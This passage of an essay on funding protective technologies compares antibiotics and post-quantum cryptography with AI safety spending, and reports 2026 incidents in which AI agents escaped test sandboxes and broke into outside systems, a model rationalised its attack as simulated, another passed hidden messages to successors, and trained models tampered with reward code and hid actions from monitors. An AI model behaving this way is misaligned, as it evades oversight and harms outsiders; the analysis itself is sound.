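A new antibiotic that kills resistant bacteria is most valuable when doctors rarely use it, because each use gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance. Hospitals therefore keep the drug for patients whom nothing else can cure. The company that developed it is paid by the dose, so this limits its revenue.

Achaogen, a small company near San Francisco, spent fifteen years developing antibiotics with help from public and charitable funders. US regulators approved its drug plazomicin in June 2018. MedCity News reports that sales that year were \$783,000 and operating losses were more than \$189 million. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, and CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019) reports that campaigners for new antibiotics saw the bankruptcy as further evidence of a broken market.

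The early sales figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it was, since plazomicin had been on the market for only about six months and most drugs start slowly. But the company had to pay for a sales force, manufacturing and further studies during that time. Grants had covered part of the research, but hardly anyone would fund the years between approval and steady income.

Many economists prefer to pay for antibiotics by subscription. A health service pays a fixed amount each year for access to the drug, whatever quantity it uses, so the company no longer profits from overuse or loses revenue when doctors use the drug sparingly. GlobalData's *Achaogen's bankruptcy is a signal to delink antibiotics revenue from sales volume* (2019) argued for this the week Achaogen went bankrupt. England's National Health Service began the best-known scheme in 2022, paying up to £10 million a year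 each for two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. In 2024 it opened the scheme to other drugs, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year. By then, the PASTEUR Act, a much larger American proposal, had repeatedly failed to pass Congress.

The results so far are modest. The English payments give two companies a predictable income and remove their reason to push for more prescriptions. However, both drugs were already on sale elsewhere when the payments began, so they are not evidence that subscriptions lead companies to develop new drugs. Any drug started because of the scheme would still be years from approval. The payments are also small, because England meant to pay only its share and hoped other rich countries would pay theirs. £10 million alone would have covered about 7% of Achaogen's operating loss for 2018.

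### Post-quantum cryptography

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that quantum computers are also thought unable to solve. It is the closest match to a safety technique whose benefits come late, because it defends against a machine that nobody has built. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) points out that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

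When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a secret key, and the website then proves its identity with a digital signature. A quantum computer would break both steps, but at different times.

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today, keep it, and read it when a quantum computer becomes available. This is a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. If someone copies a patient's records in 2026 and reads them in 2036, the harm comes in 2036, but only encryption that was already in place in 2026 could have prevented it. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the point as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years it will take to replace the encryption, and $z$ the years until the machine exists. There is a problem if

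$$x + y > z$$

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption takes five, and a computer that can break the current encryption is twelve years away. Even if the hospital starts now, everything it sends between year two and year five will become readable while it is still sensitive. The hospital therefore has to start now, even though it would finish the replacement seven years before the computer exists.

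For most signatures, $x$ is roughly zero, because an attacker cannot impersonate a website in a conversation that has already ended. The organisation only needs to finish replacing them before there is a quantum computer that can forge them. But some devices cannot change the code that checks their software updates, so a satellite or a meter built this year with old signatures may still be in service when an attacker can forge them.

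New encryption cannot protect data that somebody has already copied, so organizations have to pay for it beforehand, even though its benefit arrives no earlier.

#### Who paid for it

Public institutions and universities did most of the early work on post-quantum cryptography, and some of it was unrelated to quantum computers. Cryptographers proposed the first schemes in two of the main families in the 1970s, well before Shor's algorithm, and only later asked which existing ideas would resist it.

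In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for post-quantum cryptography standards. Researchers submitted 82 schemes and spent years trying to break one another's. After three rounds, NIST chose four schemes in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. It offered no prize money. Universities, research grants and employers paid for the entrants' time, and the reward for winning was worldwide use of their schemes.

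The competition to choose quantum-resistant cryptography standards could test defences without a quantum computer because the attack was already known. Researchers can study on paper what a quantum computer could do, and they can use ordinary computers to find other weaknesses. In 2022, an attack that ran on a laptop over a weekend broke Rainbow, one of the finalists. Researchers are still checking the defences. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for problems close to those behind the new standards, and other experts took ten days to find the mistake in it.

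Governments also had a direct interest in post-quantum cryptography that they lack in most safety research, because their own secrets are among the most valuable to steal. In 2024 the White House budget office estimated that moving federal agencies' most important systems to it would cost \$7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, according to GovCIO's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*. The government expected to use what it was paying for, as it had with the atomic bomb.

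#### Encryption and signatures compared

The post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures came out of the same competition on the same day. Only key agreement had to be adopted early to be useful, so comparing the two provides a rare test of how delayed benefits affect adoption.

Cloudflare, whose network serves nearly a fifth of all websites, switched on post-quantum key agreement for its customers in 2022, before the standards were final. By April 2026, this protected over 65% of the traffic that people, rather than automated programs, sent to the company (Cloudflare, 2026). Post-quantum certificates, which carry the signatures that prove a website's identity, have been slower to arrive. Westerbaan (2026) reported no deployment on the web in May and expected widespread use in early 2027. Cloudflare's explanation is that the new signatures add no value, "only effort", while the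 quantum computer they guard against is still far off.

The new signatures bring their benefit later, and they are also harder to adopt. A common older signature takes 384 bytes and one of the new ones takes 2,420, according to NIST's Regenscheid (2026). Key agreement also needs only the browser and the server to change, whereas signatures involve the authorities that issue certificates, the browsers that trust them and every system that must eventually refuse the old kind, because an attacker can otherwise ask a system to fall back on the old method. Difficulty therefore explains part of the gap between 65% and nothing, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the later benefit.

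Key agreement was also easy to adopt because websites could keep their old protection. Most use a hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. A company that distrusts the new mathematics loses very little by adding it, so what is called the "tax" in AI safety was close to zero.

The 65% figure came from decisions by a few large companies rather than by most website owners. Cloudflare and the browser makers turned the protection on by default, at no extra charge, for people who had never heard of it. The security company F5 counted websites instead of traffic and found that only 8.6% of the top million supported the new key agreement. It also cites a poll in which 5% of security chiefs called the subject a high priority for the near future.

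#### Whether it will be in time

Government demands became much firmer in 2026. In June, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told US agencies to replace key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031, and everything else by 2035. NIST published a plan on 27 October. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that agencies may use the old methods after 2030 only at their own risk, and not at all after 2035. These demands will affect private companies through purchasing. A draft rule for federal contractors is due in December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports that in 2027 France's security agency will stop vetting products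 that lack the new encryption.

The agencies themselves are behind on replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports an audit in which none of 24 large agencies had fully listed its vulnerable encryption, worked out the cost of replacing it and tested the replacements. Lack of money may be one reason, since a NIST engineer told FedTech (2026) that the order to compile the lists came with no new funding.

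Meanwhile, quantum computers that can break common encryption seem to have come closer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google cut the estimated size of the machine needed to break one widely used kind from 20 million quantum bits to under a million. In spring 2026 Google announced a much faster way to break another kind, and Oratomic estimated that a different type of quantum computer could break it with only 10,000 quantum bits. Cloudflare responded by moving its target for complete protection forward to 2029, a date Google had also adopted, and made digital signatures its priority.

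NIST estimates that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. At that pace, the move to the post-quantum standards published in 2024 will finish in 2034 at the earliest. Some engineers now fear that a quantum computer able to break current encryption will exist by 2030. In that case, many systems will be protected too late, even though researchers started decades ahead, the public funded the work, and companies gave much of it away. Other experts still consider it plausible that such a machine will not arrive until the 2040s, which would mean most of the work was done in time.

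### The answers side by side

| Technology | Who suffered the harm | Buyers for early versions | Who paid for development | Time to spread | What changed the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes | Passengers; on freight trains, brakemen | Yes for passenger trains, few for freight | Westinghouse, from sales | 8 years for passengers, about 30 for freight | A better valve, common standards and the 1893 Act |
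| Airbags | People in the car | About 10,000 in three years | Carmakers, under threat of regulation | About 25 years from first sale | The mandate, then crash ratings |
| Scrubbers | People downwind | Almost none without a legal duty | Equipment makers and governments | Decades, and many older stations burned cleaner coal instead | Emission limits, and the expectation of them |
| Reserve antibiotics | Patients with resistant infections | Very few, by design | Investors, governments and charities | Still limited | Subscriptions, on a small scale |
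| Post-quantum key agreement | People and states whose data thieves have stored | Given away by default | Universities, governments and large companies | Most of Cloudflare's human traffic within about 3 years of launch | Stored data, and hybrids that cost little |
| Post-quantum signatures | Anyone an attacker could impersonate | Almost none yet | The same funders | Barely begun on the web | Nearer forecasts and government deadlines |

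Protective technologies attracted investment readily when they gave paying customers a benefit they could notice, such as a faster passenger train, and slowly when they did not. Those without such a benefit needed a law, a public funder or a large company acting on its customers' behalf. Laws also took years to protect people, since railroads had nearly five years to comply and carmakers fought them for two decades.

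### Where AI differs

In most of these industries, the harm was frequent and visible before legislators acted. Railway brakemen lost fingers and lives every year, and anyone could count the casualties. For several of the worst harms from highly capable AI, there may be no such count, or the first recorded case may be a disaster. Post-quantum cryptography is the exception, but its researchers knew the attack, Shor's algorithm, in detail thirty years ahead. Nobody has an equally detailed account of how a scheming model would deceive its developers, so AI safety researchers can't check a defence on paper in the same way.

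Research on frontier AI models also requires more resources than cryptography research did. Cryptographers needed little more than mathematics and ordinary computers, so universities could do much of the work. Studying a frontier model requires access that only its developer can grant and chips that the developer could use for something else.

Few AI dangers rule out waiting as clearly as stored data does. One possible exception is a model passing hidden instructions to its successors, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did during training. If a developer learns to detect such messages only later, they may already have shaped the models it relies on. Most other failures are more like signatures than encryption, because a method that arrives just before the dangerous system would be soon enough.

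Protective techniques are easier to deploy in AI than on the railroads, because a handful of developers train the most capable models, while hundreds of owners held a million freight cars. If a technique takes few resources to run, a few companies can switch it on for everybody, as Cloudflare and the browser makers did. However, AI developers believe they are in a race in which a small loss of speed matters, and those companies were not.

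### Technologies that nobody funded

A serious weakness of this comparison is that all five technologies were actually developed. Historians seldom write about protective technologies that nobody paid to develop, because these leave no patents, sales figures or bankruptcy records. If engineers had twenty good ideas for protection, investors backed five, and all five spread, a study of those five would find a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 25%. These histories are therefore some evidence of how finished technologies spread, but very little evidence of how often useful ones never get started.

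Researchers can trace Achaogen's finances because it was a listed company that got its drug approved before it failed. A private company that abandoned a similar drug after two years would have left almost nothing to study. The cancer research described earlier avoided this problem by starting from patients instead of drugs. NIST's 82 submissions are also a partial record, because they include losing entries but only from designers who had found the time to enter.

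The historical record can also make protective technologies seem harder to fund than they were. Some unfunded ideas were bad, and historians tend to favor stories of struggle, so they may neglect protective devices that spread quickly because they were cheap and useful. For AI, the most informative record would be a list of the safety projects that developers' own researchers proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons, but developers do not normally publish this.

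## What has been spent, and what the accidents of 2026 changed

No large AI developer publishes its full safety budget, so outsiders have to estimate total spending from grants, headcounts and papers. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count as safety.

### Money from governments and charities

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a budget of about £66 million a year. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers up to £1 million each for work such as interpretability, scalable oversight and the theory of how models learn. Governments, companies and charities put in £15 million at first. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries.

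The largest charitable funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In early 2025 it offered \$40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about \$34 million in 2025, mostly to organisations concerned with AI.

These figures cover different periods and leave out many smaller funders, but they suggest that governments and charities were spending somewhere in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Anthropic raised \$81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That sum would fund all the outside safety work for about 270 years at \$300 million a year. Bengio and colleagues put developers' announced data centre investments at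 hundreds of billions of dollars.

Charities may soon have much more to give. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and a 1% stake in a company worth \$1.3 trillion is worth \$13 billion. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised \$25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", but did not say at the time how it would divide the money. Neither promise guarantees money for research whose benefits come late.

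### Developers' staff and the meaning of "safety"

The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022. Both figures leave out much of the safety work developers do, because an engineer who secures a computing cluster may never publish a paper or call the work AI safety.

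Developers sometimes disclose how many staff they have reassigned. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy starting in April 2026. If an engineer costs \$1 million a year in pay and equipment, keeping 150 engineers on that work for a full year would cost \$150 million, which is more than the UK institute's annual budget.

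It isn't obvious how much of that work counts as safety spending. Anthropic sorts its goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Suppose a developer spends \$500 million on security, \$300 million on safeguards, \$190 million on alignment and \$10 million on policy. Suppose also that all but \$40 million of the alignment money pays for human feedback and other training that improves the product. One analyst could honestly report \$1 billion of safety spending and another \$40 million, and a critic would need to see which categories each had counted before objecting.

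The wide definition is fair to developers, since stealing a dangerous model or using it to attack a hospital would do real harm. But a rising total under that definition is weak evidence of more investment in techniques whose benefits appear only at high capability. In this example, the developer could double its security budget, halve its spending on long-range research and still announce a 48% increase in safety spending.

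### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies. OpenAI said that 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go to this problem over the four years.

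Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. The company had not explained how to calculate the share. It might have meant a fifth of the 2023 stock in each of the four years, or a fifth in total by the end of the four years.

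That summer, several US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep the promise. OpenAI replied that it had always intended the promise to cover safety work across the whole company. Sam Altman also wrote that the company would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to such work.

The new wording changed both what the percentage applied to and what counted towards it. OpenAI has said that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The promised amount may have been larger, because a company can secure chips before it installs them. A fifth of the 2025 capacity would be 0.38 gigawatts, but under the new wording OpenAI could count filters, evaluations and perhaps feedback training towards it.

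OpenAI has not published the figures outsiders would need to check either version. The promise was unusual because it reserved resources in advance for a technique that would earn little early on. The team still had to ask for chips that other teams could use to build products, and it had no way to enforce its claim to them.

### What it would be worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society should be willing to pay, using the same method as US agencies when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American policymakers value an existing life at about \$10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth \$100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is \$5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

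This is the most a complete solution would be worth. If the spending removed only a fifth of the risk, it would be worth about \$1,000 per person a year, or a little over 1% of GDP. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered, even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is around \$300 billion.

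The size of the risk matters most, and nobody can measure it. Gilson (2026) explains that Jones is considering the risk that someone uses AI to kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus, or that a superintelligent system does so itself. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, admires the simplicity of the analysis but points to huge uncertainty about its parameters. If the true risk is 0.01%, a hundred times smaller than in the example, removing a fifth of it would still be worth about \$3 billion a year, around ten times what governments and charities seem to spend.

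The other large assumption is that money reduces the risk. Dividing \$300 billion among the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate would give each about \$270 million a year, more than they could usefully spend. The best amount to spend is also usually well below the break-even amount, as in Gordon and Loeb's model.

Jones's figure makes more sense as the cost of all precautions, including slower progress. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP because of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By that accounting, a developer that delays a model is also spending money on safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's figure to claim that safety spending is more than a thousand times too small (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). If the figure for current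 spending covers only safety research, it can't be compared directly with Jones's figure for all precautions.

### The break-ins

Developers test a model's hacking skills by giving it practice targets, usually with its safeguards turned off to show its full ability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in such a test escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. thezvi adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the break-in.

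On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to escape. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In one case, the model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

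OpenAI had another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In all these cases the harm or threat fell partly on outsiders. But those outsiders found out within months which company was responsible, so the developers bore more of the consequences than they usually would.

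### How the developers responded

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the models it planned to release next. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that isolating its research systems more strongly was very costly and caused major delays. The company moved safety and alignment experiments to the new, more isolated systems first.

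OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. If the monitoring system reports a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

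After the September escape, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and now trains them without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company used a vast amount of computing power to run agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. The systems still had a few outside connections for purposes like logging, and the agents found a way to get some internet access through almost all of them.

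OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI kept the underlying model and hopes to train it again, so it did not lose the whole investment.

Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Before restarting its own hacking tests, it built a detector that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the test and alerts a person. It adapted the detector for training, taking care not to reward models for learning to evade it. It now requires outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and that the task has a solution, since an agent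 with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of the sandbox.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. In a safety case, unlike an ordinary test report, the developer must explain why its evidence supports the conclusion.

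OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability, which makes the arguments less rigorous than those for an aircraft. Its guidelines ask developers to remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The last measure avoids the hidden cheating that Baker and colleagues saw.

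The proposals would also let any one of several senior managers at a developer veto a training run, and the managers in charge of the run would answer for safety in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would give capability managers a personal reason to fund safety work, and they mostly lack one otherwise. Unless the managers demanded evidence that existing methods cannot provide, it would not help techniques whose benefits appear only at high capability.

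### Protection now and research for later

Most of the new effort protects the developer from the next break-in. The table sorts the main measures by when they bring a benefit.

| Measure | Benefit now | Possible benefit at higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed training systems | Fewer break-ins, and less theft of models and research | Limited, if a model can find flaws that its developer cannot |
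| Monitoring of agents | Staff can stop an attack while it is under way | Depends on models that cannot hide their intentions |
| Shelving a misaligned model | Customers avoid an agent that misreports its work | Little, unless researchers learn what caused the fault |
| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | More reliable products | Fewer models that learn to pursue a score at any cost |
| Safety cases | Evidence for regulators and the public | Demand for methods that can show a model has no hidden aims |
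| Experiments on how misbehaviour develops | A better choice of training tasks | Knowledge of failures that nobody has seen in use |

Altman called the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. By that account, the safety decision had an immediate commercial reason. The monitoring has one too, since OpenAI would lose customers, and perhaps its freedom to train models, after another break-in. Under the wording OpenAI adopted in 2024, monitoring could also count towards the 20% promise, even if the company spent nothing more on the problem that prompted the promise.

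An Anthropic experiment is the clearest example of new research with a later benefit. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks on which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. In other tests, it tampered with the program that calculated its reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several models Anthropic had already released behaved much better in the hacking simulations.

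The mixture of tasks was far worse than in ordinary training, and another AI model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so the experiment does not show how often such failures happen. But it adds to the evidence from Anthropic's 2025 study that cheating on ordinary tasks can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. A developer that removes the cause might prevent failures it has never observed. However, even this research has an early commercial use, so Anthropic had good reason to begin it without a public accident.

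### Whether outside work replaces company work

If accidents make companies spend more on safety, preventing accidents could make them spend less. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that funders should take this into account. If a charity pays for work that a company would soon have done anyway for commercial reasons, the company saves money and total spending on safety hardly changes.

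The post also argues that visible failures alarm companies, governments and voters, who then demand more safety. When outside researchers prevent some of those failures, they weaken that demand. The post therefore favors funding work that companies have little reason to do and that leaves the number of visible failures roughly unchanged, such as ambitious alignment research, political advocacy, and methods for verifying an international treaty.

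A small model shows how the replacement could be partial. Let $E$ be the total effort on visible failures, $x$ the part that outsiders pay for, and $W$ the number of warnings. Without any effort there would be $w$ warnings, and each unit of effort prevents $b$ of them. The company supplies $a$ units of effort for each warning that remains:

$$W = w - bE, \qquad E = aW + x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{aw + x}{1 + ab}$$

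Suppose $w$ is 40, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is 3. With no outside work, the company supplies 30 units and ten warnings remain. If a charity then pays for 8 units, the company cuts its own effort to 24, so society gains only 2 units and eight warnings remain.

Outside funding displaces more of companies' own spending as companies become more responsive. If $a$ were only 0.5, each unit of outside funding would add two-thirds of a unit to the total instead of a quarter. If the July incidents made developers take warnings more seriously, the same grant for containment research probably achieves less now than it would have in June.

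However, outside work that reveals failures instead of preventing them can lead a company to do more safety work rather than replace it. If an audit reveals four more failures, the company in the example adds three units of effort. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

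Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$, so the example only shows how the effect would work. The argument is most persuasive for work that is close to what developers already do and that several of them could start within months.

### How much the accidents caused

The timing suggests that the break-ins changed what developers did, but capability was rising at the same time. OpenAI said it paused in August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy already required it to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

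Anthropic made some of its largest changes before any of the incidents became public. In April it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month, because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those tasks only after repairing them. Also in April, it moved the 150 engineers because it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

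Anthropic could see those problems in its own records and did not need an accident to act on them. But its spring campaign missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models broke into real systems. Anthropic checked these only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The July accident therefore seems to have prompted a check that good planning had not, and a rival benefited without paying for it.

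### How long the response lasts

The pauses were short. Most of the teams Anthropic reassigned in April had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before the break-ins became known.

The changes to routine have lasted longer. In November OpenAI still required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and it said these requirements were slowing its releases. The monitoring still uses computing power every day. Dropping such a rule takes a decision that somebody may have to defend, while a reassigned engineer returns to the old job unless somebody decides otherwise.

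Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that the effort can continue without another accident, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He said its main purposes were better security for the company's models and better alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). UA.News reports that smaller research projects are continuing during the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if its security is still inadequate in January.

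Only about five months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and the September escape renewed the alarm midway through that period. A fair test of what the accidents changed would be a long stretch without incidents. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors. Each month without an incident will make that loss harder to justify to shareholders.

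### Failures that give no warning

A company that responds to accidents will be slow to fix failures that do not cause any. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report, though most news coverage led with something else. The gap ended before the summer's break-ins, so alarm over them could not have prompted the fix, but it had lasted eleven months even though Anthropic built the filters itself.

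The break-ins also went unnoticed until somebody looked. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests will help if later models fail in the same way. They are much less likely to catch a model that behaves well in every hacking exercise but misbehaves while helping to train its successor.

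Some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, as Anthropic notes about its automated safety researchers. Searching for weaknesses before they cause trouble helps to some extent, and OpenAI's agents found many. But they were looking for routes to the internet, a failure the company already knew how to recognise. Interpretability and scalable oversight research have not yet solved the problem of finding a hidden aim without knowing what it would look like.

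The forum argument has the same limit. Its author accepts that warnings stop being useful once AI systems could take control, because the next failure might be the takeover itself, and admits to not knowing when that point will come. After that point, a company that relied on accidents to guide its research would have no guidance, and the research it had put off might take years.

### Choosing what to fund

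The forum post suggests that more accidents of moderate size would be welcome, and that preventing them may even do slight harm if it takes a larger shock to produce a treaty. Most funders will not want to go that far. They can accept that companies will pay for their own containment without wanting it to fail. Moderate accidents still have victims, no one can choose their size, and governments may respond badly to a shock.

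Funders can apply the argument more practically by asking, before making a grant, whether a developer would do the same work within a few months. OpenAI and Anthropic would now probably build a better sandbox or a faster monitor in that time. A smaller developer that has had no public accident and cannot spare 150 engineers may not, so publishing a good containment method can still help.

Independent checking is a stronger candidate. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings, and a company has little reason to pay an outsider to prove that its repairs do not work. Long-range research into hidden aims and oversight is another, because the accidents gave developers little additional commercial reason to do it.

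The sums are small enough that the choice of where to spend them matters. At \$1 million per engineer, a \$10 million grant for containment would add ten people for a year. One developer temporarily assigned 150 people to the same work. If the grant went to the Alignment Project instead, it would increase that project's £27 million by more than a quarter.

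## Ways of paying for safety before it pays for itself

The argument's fifth premise is that no government, charity, insurer or other payer fills the funding gap in time. Grants could fill it by paying researchers directly now. Purchase promises, legal requirements, liability for damages and insurance could make a technique worth money to the developer sooner than customer demand would.

### Grants and public laboratories

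A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work, so researchers can proceed even if the benefits would come late or go mostly to others. The funder's difficulty is choosing what to support. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems. Developers already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so they have probably left more easy progress to be made in risk reduction, and a grant there is less likely to fund work they would have done anyway.

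Predicting what developers will leave undone is hard. In December 2023, Guest and colleagues gave examples of work that developers might neglect, including honest AI, systems that avoid gaining unnecessary power, ways to detect new behavior in a system, and deliberately misaligned test models. Reviewers of their paper disagreed with some of these. Anthropic and OpenAI have since studied misaligned models, so a funder who relied on the list might have paid for work that developers were going to do anyway.

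Safety grants can also end up paying for capability research. Both kinds of work need the same chips and skills, and experts can disagree in good faith about which one a project mainly serves. Guest and colleagues think the danger is greatest in large programmes with broad aims, such as a loosely described "CERN for AI safety". They would require applicants to explain how a project specifically reduces risk, and have outside experts challenge the explanation.

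Even a successful safety grant can do harm if it makes a system safe enough for the developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. For example, releasing a model might be worth \$3 billion to society, including \$1 billion to the developer, but might also cause a \$100 billion harm, of which the developer would bear \$10 billion. If the chance of the harm is 20%, the developer's expected loss is \$2 billion, more than its \$1 billion benefit, so it withholds the model. If a new technique cuts the chance to 5%, the developer's expected loss falls to \$500 million and it releases the model. Society then faces an expected harm of \$5 billion for a benefit of \$3 billion.

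Release would be worthwhile for society if the chance were 2%. The funder could pay for the work needed to reach that figure, but the developer has no reason to wait for it. Guest and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to block releases that carry more risk than society accepts.

Public laboratories can keep a team on one problem for longer than most grants last. If a finding would help both safety and capability, they can share it with only a limited group, though fewer researchers can then check the work. They depend on developers for access to the most capable models and on politicians for their budgets.

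### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against diseases that mainly affect poor countries, such as malaria.

The promise is meant to solve a bargaining problem. A company must spend money on research and factories before it negotiates a price. By then it cannot get the money back, so the buyer can push the price down towards the cost of manufacturing. A company that expects this will spend less from the start. Tsoy's AI supplier underinvests for much the same reason.

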